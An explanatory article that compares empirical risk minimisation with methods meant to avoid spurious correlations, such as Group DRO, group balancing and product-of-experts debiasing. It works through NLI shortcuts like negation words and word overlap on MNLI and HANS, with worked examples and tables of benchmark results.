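# Do methods that avoid spurious correlations beat empirical risk minimisation out of distribution?

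## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, for example film reviews into positive and negative. Developers usually build one by collecting examples that people have already labelled and running a learning algorithm, which adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its labels match the human ones. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or plain training, which picks the parameters with the lowest average error on the training examples. ERM works well when new data resemble the training data, but accuracy can fall a long way when they differ, often because the classifier learned a pattern peculiar to its training set. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. They disagree about whether those methods beat ERM on unfamiliar data, partly because "unfamiliar" covers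 several quite different tests.

### Plain training and shortcuts

Suppose a training set has *n* examples, each an input *x* with a label *y*. A loss function ℓ gives a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gets an example badly wrong. ERM chooses

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The ERM formula weights every example equally and has no term for why a feature of the input goes together with a label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that an ERM model will therefore favour a feature unrelated to the task if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the features that matter.

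Suppose a training set has 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, from a year of bad horror films. The word "horror" appears in 450 of the negative reviews and 50 of the positive ones. A classifier that labelled a review negative if it contained "horror", and positive otherwise, would be right 90% of the time, even though the word doesn't express the reviewer's opinion. The word is a *shortcut*, a feature that a model can use instead of doing the task because it has a *spurious correlation* with the label. Words like "gripping" and "tedious" are *core features*, because their relation to the label stays the same when the genre or the year changes. A positive review that contains "horror" is a *shortcut-conflicting example*, because the shortcut points to the wrong label.

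Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it comes from coincidence or a third factor rather than causation. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, studied 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. They also show that the causal definition can mislead a forecaster. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, and neither causes the other, yet the brightness is a usable predictor of the tide. Accuracy on later data depends on whether the correlation lasts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this criterion, defining a spurious correlation as one that people have reason to think will change or vanish in later data. On this definition nobody can tell from the training set alone whether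 "horror" is spurious, because that depends on next year's horror films.

Researchers also divide the data into groups and environments. A *group* is usually one label together with one value of the shortcut. The film reviews fall into four groups: 450 negative reviews with "horror", 450 positive ones without it, and two groups of 50 in which the shortcut fails. An *environment* is a part of the training data, and the strength of the shortcut differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. Cows look the same in both sets but the link between cows and grass varies, and an algorithm can use that variation to distinguish the cow from the grass. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data discards this information.

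### Natural language inference and two of its shortcuts

Much of the evidence on text comes from natural language inference (NLI). The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The core feature is the relation between the meanings of the two sentences.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) by giving about 2,500 crowd workers the captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true),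 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The training set and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

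The hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI were written by crowdworkers, who were asked for true, neutral and false sentences to match each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI and 53.9% of the matched MNLI test set right, where guessing the most common label gets about 35%. One reason is that the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of a contradiction. The pairs are labelled correctly, but the sample is skewed because workers wrote few true or neutral hypotheses with a negation in them.

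The other relevant shortcut is word overlap. A worker can write a true sentence by deleting words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. With three equally common labels, about 96% of fully overlapping hypotheses are entailed.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the negation shortcut to divide MNLI examples into six groups, according to which of the three labels they have and whether the hypothesis contains one of the four negation words. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, less than 1%, are entailments with a negation word.

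A dataset may offer a shortcut that a particular model does not use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data, which becomes a problem when a model bases its decisions on it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) deleted the premises from the MNLI development set and ran several trained models on what was left. An older network still got 45.2% right, but BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, got 35.5%, no better than guessing. This is only weak evidence that BERT does not rely on shortcuts in the remaining sentence, because it never met a missing premise in training and may behave differently on ordinary pairs. A better test keeps both sentences and uses examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

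### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test for word overlap and called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Among the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 entailments and 261 non-entailments. A model that labelled all of these pairs as entailments would make 261 mistakes in 392,702 training examples, fewer than one in a thousand, so correcting them would barely reduce the training loss that ERM minimises. About half of the 261 also have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

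HANS targets three versions of the overlap rule, each narrower than the one before. For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They took care to make the sentences plausible and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

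The table gives the results for BERT after ordinary training on MNLI. Its accuracy on the MNLI test set was 84%.

| A premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Example where the rule fails | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
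| a complete grammatical part of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would give 50% in every cell. Where the rule fails, three older networks scored between 1% and 11%, about the same as BERT or worse. BERT's six figures average about 55%, close to chance, even though it answered "entailment" almost every time. A single HANS score therefore doesn't show whether a model is guessing or giving the same answer to nearly everything.

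Difficulty does not explain the pattern. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, with nearly equal accuracy on the entailments (75%) and the non-entailments (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT could also learn the task, but MNLI provided little training signal for telling entailments from non-entailments on pairs like these. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT got essentially everything right.

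### Four tests under one name

HANS is one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) test, meaning a test on data from a different distribution than the training data. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 400 papers that test generalisation in language processing and found no real agreement on which kinds matter or how to assess them. Four kinds of test are common in comparisons with ERM.

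The most drastic of them reverses the shortcut. The usual example is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues. In the version that *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes, the colour agrees with the label on 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A model that scores below chance on that test set must be relying on colour, so the test is good evidence of dependence on one known feature, and it shows how far accuracy can fall. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where colour matched 98% of the training labels, ERM fell to 14% on reversed data while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85%. But the experimenter chooses the reversal, so the result doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.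 The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a version of Colored MNIST in which ERM trailed a model given only grey images by 13 percentage points with 500 training examples, and by 3 with 2,000.

Worst-group accuracy needs no new data, because the tester splits ordinary test data into groups and reports the lowest group's score. On MNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that an ERM model with 82.5% average accuracy reached only 65.7% in the worst of its six groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that this group tends to be the neutral pairs with a negation word. If only the proportions of the groups change, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't drop below the lowest one, even if the proportions are reversed. This guarantee covers only the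 chosen groups, so a model could do well on all six negation groups and still fail on word overlap. Scores for small groups are also noisy, and Sagawa and colleagues had to move half of MNLI into validation and test sets to get enough examples of the rare groups.

A challenge set such as HANS consists of examples written so that a known shortcut fails. It can show *which* wrong rule a model follows, down to the type of sentence, which a worst-group score can't. A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that template-made sentences also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the shortcut, such as syntax, so a change in score can have more than one cause. A model may also learn the templates. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues added most of the HANS sentence types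 to the training set and held back a few. On one held-back type, passive sentences where the answer is "entailment", BERT's accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%, probably because the added examples included many passives with the opposite answer.

A natural shift is a change of source that nobody designed around a shortcut, such as from one genre to another or from film reviews to tweets. It comes closest to what happens when people use a classifier. Williams and colleagues give an early example with a network called ESIM. After training on MNLI, it scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones, so the change of genre made almost no difference. On SNLI the same model scored 60.7%, while an ESIM trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. Different label definitions probably don't explain this gap, since *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*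 (2018) points out that the annotators of both corpora worked from very similar instructions. It is much harder to tell what does explain it, because SNLI's photo captions differ from MNLI's government reports in vocabulary, sentence length and subject, and a natural shift changes all of these at once.

Testing on a different dataset may also leave the shortcut in place. Negation words are associated with the contradiction label in both SNLI and MNLI, because workers wrote both corpora in the same way. A model that learns to rely on negation words in one corpus can therefore still benefit from them in the other. A method that removes this reliance could lose accuracy on that test while gaining accuracy on HANS.

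### A break-even example

How much the choice of test matters is a matter of simple arithmetic. Go back to the invented film reviews and suppose two models, also invented. Model A comes from plain training and leans on the word "horror". It gets 98% right where the shortcut agrees with the label and 50% where it conflicts. Model B comes from a method that suppresses the shortcut, and gets 90% right in both cases. If a share *s* of the test reviews are ones on which the shortcut agrees, then

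$$\text{accuracy of A} = 0.98\,s + 0.50\,(1-s) = 0.50 + 0.48\,s$$

while B stays at 0.90 whatever *s* is. The two are level when *s* = 0.40/0.48, or 83.3%.

| Share of test reviews where the shortcut agrees | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 93.2% | 90% |
| 83.3% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 74% | 90% |
| 10%, the shortcut reversed | 54.8% | 90% |
| 0%, conflicting examples only | 50% | 90% |

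On data like the training data, A wins by 3.2 points. B wins only when fewer than 83.3% of the examples agree with the shortcut, though its lead can then grow to 40 points. A paper that tests on reversed data will therefore report a large win for B, but a company whose customers keep writing the same sort of reviews would do better with A. The table is of limited help for a natural shift, because *s* is unknown and the accuracies of 98, 50 and 90% may change with the new text.

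Real models behave in much the same way. In the Colored MNIST experiments of *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, ERM did well when the test colours agreed with the labels about as often as in training, and got worse as the level of agreement moved away from that. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that, for a class of regression models, there is a trade-off between avoiding the spurious correlation and reducing test error on data like the training data. An ERM model that uses a shortcut is therefore still doing what it was trained to do, which is to reduce average error on the training data.

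Summary figures can hide poor performance on individual test sets. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports the accuracy of standard methods on three Colored MNIST test sets, two that keep the colour shortcut and one that reverses it. Accuracy is high on two and poor on the third, so the same models have a good median and a very poor worst case. Rankings can also differ between datasets when the measure is the same. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of many methods on two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, and found a negative correlation, meaning that methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

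We therefore can't say whether a method beats ERM without specifying the test distribution. In the film review example, the answer depends on whether more or fewer than five in six future reviews will fit the old pattern, and we can't learn that proportion from the training set.

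## How much is gained when the groups are labelled?

Developers don't know the break-even share of the film review example when they train a model. If every training example has a group label, they can instead train for the worst possible mix of groups. Having these labels is the most favourable case for any method meant to avoid shortcuts, because someone has already identified the shortcut and checked every example for it. The best-known method that uses labels this way is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on MNLI and two image datasets in 2019.

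### Training for the worst group

Suppose group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* training examples. The model's average loss on that group is

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

and Group DRO chooses the parameters whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

ERM minimises a weighted average of the same group losses, in which a group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight. Of the two invented film review models described earlier, Model A has an average error of 6.8% on the training mix and 50% in its worst groups, while Model B has an error of 10% in every group. With the error rate as the loss, Model A therefore does better on ERM's objective and Model B does better on Group DRO's.

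The same objective can take a second form, with a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The weights are the group proportions of an imaginary test set. The worst such test set consists entirely of the worst group, so the two formulas agree. The second form is easier to train with because the weights can change gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which switched to the group with the highest loss at every step, was sometimes unstable.

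Training repeats five steps, which Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, write out in full as part of a longer algorithm:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(*η<sub>q</sub>*ℓ), where *η<sub>q</sub>* is a small step size.
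4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, and the loss is 2 on the rare group and 0.1 on the common one. With a step size of 0.1, ten draws from each group would raise the rare group's weight to 0.87 if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the rare group's loss falls as its weight grows, and if that loss drops below the common group's, weight shifts back to the common group.

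### Why the network must not fit everything

This procedure achieves almost nothing if the network can fit all its training data. A model with zero loss on every example has zero average loss and zero worst-group loss, so it is already optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. Large networks such as BERT get very close to that point. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI for 20 passes through the data, and then again for only 3, with these accuracies:

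| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 passes | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| ERM, 3 passes | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

After 20 passes over the training data, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 99% in training and 66% in testing, so it had largely memorised the rare examples. Stopping early cut the gap from 33 points to 6. Early stopping did not help ERM, because a model that can't fit every example will get some wrong, and under ERM those are the ones that add least to the average loss.

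Stopping early is one form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Another is adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On this dataset, a penalty thousands of times stronger than usual raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% and lowered ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%. For BERT on MNLI, stronger penalties did not help, and all of the improvement came from stopping early.

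### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler idea is to make the groups equally large and then train in the ordinary way. The MNLI training set that Sagawa and colleagues built has these groups:

| Label | No negation word in the hypothesis | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On MNLI that leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, about 4%. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often, so each entailment with a negation word is drawn about 44 times as often as one without. In both cases a negation word no longer predicts the label.

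Reweighting and subsampling differ when a network can fit every training example. Once the network has fitted an example, giving that example more weight has no further effect, so reweighting needs regularisation for the same reason Group DRO does. Subsampling removes, before training, the examples that made the shortcut useful.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on four datasets. In one, CivilComments, a model must classify comments from online forums as toxic or not. The shortcut is a mention of an identity, such as "Muslim", "Black" or "female". Of the comments that mention one, 16.4% are toxic, against 7.9% of the rest, so a model may learn to flag harmless comments about these groups of people. In another, CelebA, the model must classify photographs of celebrities by hair colour, and the shortcut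 is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.6% | 61.3% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 69.6% | 72.0% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 68.9% | 71.8% | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

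On average, subsampling comes within 1.7 points of Group DRO, and it took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. Group DRO leads only because of MNLI, where it gained 10.4 points over ERM and balancing gained at most 2. Without MNLI, subsampling would lead by 82.2% to 81.3%, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the three methods on any of the other datasets. In earlier experiments on MNLI by Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting reached 64.8% in the worst group, slightly less than ERM, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

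Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing MNLI discards a lot of useful data to remove a shortcut that affects few examples. Only 7% of the hypotheses contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Lost data can't be the whole explanation, since subsampling works well on Waterbirds even though it leaves only 224 of 4,795 pictures. But the background there matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so breaking that link helps much more than it does on MNLI.

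A more basic weakness of fixed weights is that a group's size doesn't show how hard it is to learn. Group DRO sets its weights by each group's loss, so it can give less weight to a small group that turns out to be easy. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the Group DRO solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a non-convex example with two data points, in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

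Even the ERM row in the table benefits from group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, Group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% of ERM with group labels for validation only. A developer who can afford to label only the training set or the validation set is therefore better off labelling the validation set.

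### The cost in average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, reports both figures. In its versions of MNLI and CivilComments, the smallest group has 0.7% of the training data (in CivilComments, 1,003 of 148,304 comments). Its version of CivilComments has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints the benchmark's results beside those of newer methods, including its own, SCER. All the methods start from BERT.

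| Method | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.9% | 66.8% | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Resampling | 77.2% | 72.3% | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.1% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 70.6% |
| LISA | 80.3% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 73.7% |
| PDE | 69.1% | 65.8% | 86.3% | 71.5% |
| ElRep | 69.0% | 66.8% | 79.0% | 70.5% |
| SCER | 80.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 74.0% |

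The figures for the first four methods are somewhat optimistic because, when group labels were available, *Change is Hard* selected models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table therefore shows the best each method could reach, which is higher than a developer should expect.

On MNLI, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 9 to 11 points over ERM with little change in average accuracy, which is 0.2 points above ERM's here and was 1.4 points below it in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. On CivilComments, it gains 6.9 points in the worst group but loses 3.6 points of average accuracy, which means 36 more mistakes in every 1,000 comments. Resampling does better there on both measures, gaining 9.6 points in the worst group and losing 3.2 on average.

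Whether the lower average accuracy is worth accepting depends on the test data, as in the film review example. Suppose a share *w* of a website's comments comes from the group where ERM does worst, and the rest follow the benchmark's mix. Then ERM gets 85.4(1 − *w*) + 63.7*w* percent right, and Group DRO gets at least 81.8(1 − *w*) + 70.6*w*, because 70.6% is its lowest accuracy on any group. Group DRO is ahead once *w* passes 34%, and resampling once it passes 25%. For the MNLI results of Sagawa and colleagues, the same calculation gives 11%. These groups can be as small as 0.7% of the training data, so a developer who cares only about total mistakes needs to expect a big change in the mix. Even if the mix stays the same, wanting to treat comments on every identity equally well is a reason to accept the lower average.

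Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. In a toxicity filter, precision for the toxic class is the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

### Newer methods

The last four rows of the table list methods intended to improve on Group DRO and balancing. LISA (2022) blends pairs of training examples, for instance two with the same label but different values of the shortcut. PDE (2023) starts from a small balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages. ElRep (2025) penalises the size of the network's internal representation of each example.

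SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, adds two terms to Group DRO. It first averages the network's internal representations within each group. The difference between two groups with the same label and different shortcut values gives a "spurious direction", and the difference between two groups with different labels and the same shortcut value gives a "core direction". The training loss is then

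$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$$

where the spurious term grows as the classifier's final layer relies more on the spurious direction, and the core term does the same for the core direction. The two λs set how much each term counts.

SCER narrowly has the highest worst-group accuracy in both columns, beating Group DRO by 0.8 points on MNLI and LISA by 0.3 on CivilComments. Over three runs, its results had standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 points respectively. In a separate comparison under different settings, Park and colleagues report a larger lead on MNLI, 77.9% against 73.5% for Group DRO with early stopping. Most of that lead comes from the weak baseline, since Group DRO had reached 77.7% in 2019 and 78.0% in 2021. On MNLI, PDE and ElRep have average accuracies 12 points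 below ERM's and don't improve worst-group accuracy. Park and colleagues produced these MNLI results themselves, so better tuning might improve them.

On MNLI, the gap between ERM and the best method with group labels has barely changed, from about 11 points in 2019 to about 10 now. On CivilComments, the best worst-group accuracy has risen from 72.0% in 2021 to 74.0%, though the two studies chose their models differently. Comparing studies is especially risky on this dataset because the score depends on how researchers define the groups. Group DRO scores 70.6% with 16 groups, but 80.4% in a study that merged the eight identities into one, leaving four groups.

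### The same groups in other proportions

All these results concern what Yang and colleagues call subpopulation shift, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data and only the proportions change. The MNLI experiments fit this description closely because Sagawa and colleagues pooled the original training and development sets, shuffled them and split them again. Entailments with a negation word in the test set therefore come from the same genres and pool of crowd workers as those in the training set.

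Outside a benchmark, the contents of a group can change too. Jo and colleagues tested this on images by altering only the smallest group. In CelebA that group is blond men, and they put those without glasses in the training set and those with glasses in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average barely changed (92.6% to 92.4%). Part of the drop may be because blond men with glasses are harder to classify, but that can't explain all of it, because an extension of Group DRO that is also designed to handle small changes within each group reached 72.1% on the same pictures. Other changes had smaller effects. Group DRO lost 7 points when the rare group's digits were rotated by 90 degrees in a coloured-digit dataset, and about 2 points when the rare group in Waterbirds switched from waterfowl to seabirds, after a correction for mislabelled birds.

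A group may also be missing from the training data, in which case Group DRO cannot upweight it. In another coloured-digit experiment, Park and colleagues removed one of the four groups from training. Accuracy in the worst group was 9.7% for ERM, 44.1% for Group DRO and 59.6% for SCER. Inexact labels do less harm. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

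The MNLI group labels are also inexact, since they cover only four negation words. A hypothesis such as "The doctor didn't sleep" counts as having no negation, so Group DRO doesn't directly discourage the model from using "didn't" as a sign of contradiction. None of the MNLI and CivilComments scores above measure performance on text from a new source, such as tweets instead of forum comments, where every group changes at once.

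## Does discounting known shortcuts help on natural language inference?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but developers often know only what the shortcut is, such as word overlap in MNLI. In 2019 three teams proposed nearly the same way to use that knowledge: He, Zha and Wang in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*; Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*; and Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. All three train a weak model that uses only the shortcut, then make the main model learn mostly from the examples the weak model gets wrong. Other researchers keep ordinary training but edit, generate or delete training examples. Most of these methods raise accuracy on HANS by 4 to 13 points, but they help much less on tests not built around the same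 shortcut.

### Training alongside a bias-only model

Researchers call the weak model a *bias-only model*. To capture word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs, including the percentage of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. To capture shortcuts within the hypothesis, such as negation words, Mahabadi and colleagues used a classifier that reads only the hypothesis.

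For a given pair of sentences, let *b<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* the main model's probability. During training, the two models make a joint prediction:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

This is a *product of experts*. In practice the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them. Training minimises the loss −log *p̂<sub>y</sub>*, where *y* is the correct label, by updating only the main model's parameters. At test time the developer discards the bias-only model and uses *p* alone.

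A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss on the correct label's logit determines how strongly an example pushes that score up. It is *p<sub>y</sub>* − 1 under ERM and *p̂<sub>y</sub>* − 1 under product of experts. Suppose the main model is untrained and gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, so that *p̂* equals *b*. The gradients are then:

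| Bias-only model's probability for the correct label | ERM | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the shortcut agrees with the label) | −0.67 | −0.10 |
| 0.33 (no shortcut) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.05 (the shortcut conflicts with the label) | −0.67 | −0.95 |

The gradient from the conflicting example is 9.5 times as large as the gradient from the agreeing one, while under ERM the two are equal. The conflicting example's gradient remains larger in magnitude than under ERM after the main model has learned the right answer. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the bias-only model gives a wrong label 0.9, with the rest split evenly in both cases, the gradient is −0.51, compared with −0.10 under ERM.

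MNLI shows how this can remove a shortcut. Of its 2,419 fully overlapping training pairs, 2,158 (89%) are entailments. Under ERM, these push an untrained model's "entailment" score up by 2,158 × 0.67, or about 1,439, while the other 261 push it down by only 87. The model soon associates overlap with entailment. Adding a bias-only model that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.89 on all of these pairs changes the upward push to 2,158 × 0.11 and the downward push to 261 × 0.89. Both are about 233, so they cancel. The main model then gains nothing from overlap alone and has to find some other difference between the 261 pairs and the rest.

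Clark and colleagues justify the product with a probability argument. Split the input *x* into the shortcut *x<sub>s</sub>* and everything else, *x<sub>r</sub>*. If the two are independent once the label is known, and the labels are equally common, then

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x_r)\; p(y \mid x_s)$$

The bias-only model supplies the second factor, so a main model that makes the product accurate should supply the first, a prediction without the shortcut. If the independence assumption fails, the main model can overcorrect. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding artificial tokens to MNLI. The first token usually named the correct label, and a last token marked the examples where the first was random. The bias-only model saw only the first token. On the marked examples, the main model learned to offset the bias-only model's error. It gave the label named by the first token an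 average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give 33%.

Their remedy, learned-mixin, raises *b<sub>k</sub>* to a power that the main model sets for each example, so training can switch off the bias-only model where it is unreliable. On this test, learned-mixin reached 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain product and 63.2% for ERM. But the main model can also learn to switch off the bias-only model everywhere and learn the shortcut itself.

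A simpler use of the bias-only model is to multiply the ordinary loss on each example by 1 − *b<sub>y</sub>*. The *debiased focal loss* of Mahabadi and colleagues multiplies it by (1 − *b<sub>y</sub>*)², which cuts the weight of an example with *b<sub>y</sub>* = 0.9 to 0.01. These weights do little if *b<sub>y</sub>* is about the same for every example. Clark and colleagues tried an artificial token that usually ruled out one wrong label without identifying the right one. Reweighting then scored 70.4%, close to ERM's 68.1%, while the product scored 77.3%.

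### Gains on HANS and the spread between runs

The table compares these methods on BERT trained on MNLI, with a bias-only model for word overlap. It includes a third study, *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), which proposes its own method, confidence regularisation. The ± figures are standard deviations over four or five runs.

| Study | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
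| Clark and colleagues | ERM | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| | Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Mahabadi and colleagues | ERM | 84.5% | 61.9 ± 1.9% |
| | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3 ± 0.6% |
| | Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3 ± 0.2% |
| Utama and colleagues | ERM | 84.6% | 61.1 ± 1.1% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2 ± 2.6% |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 69.1 ± 1.2% |

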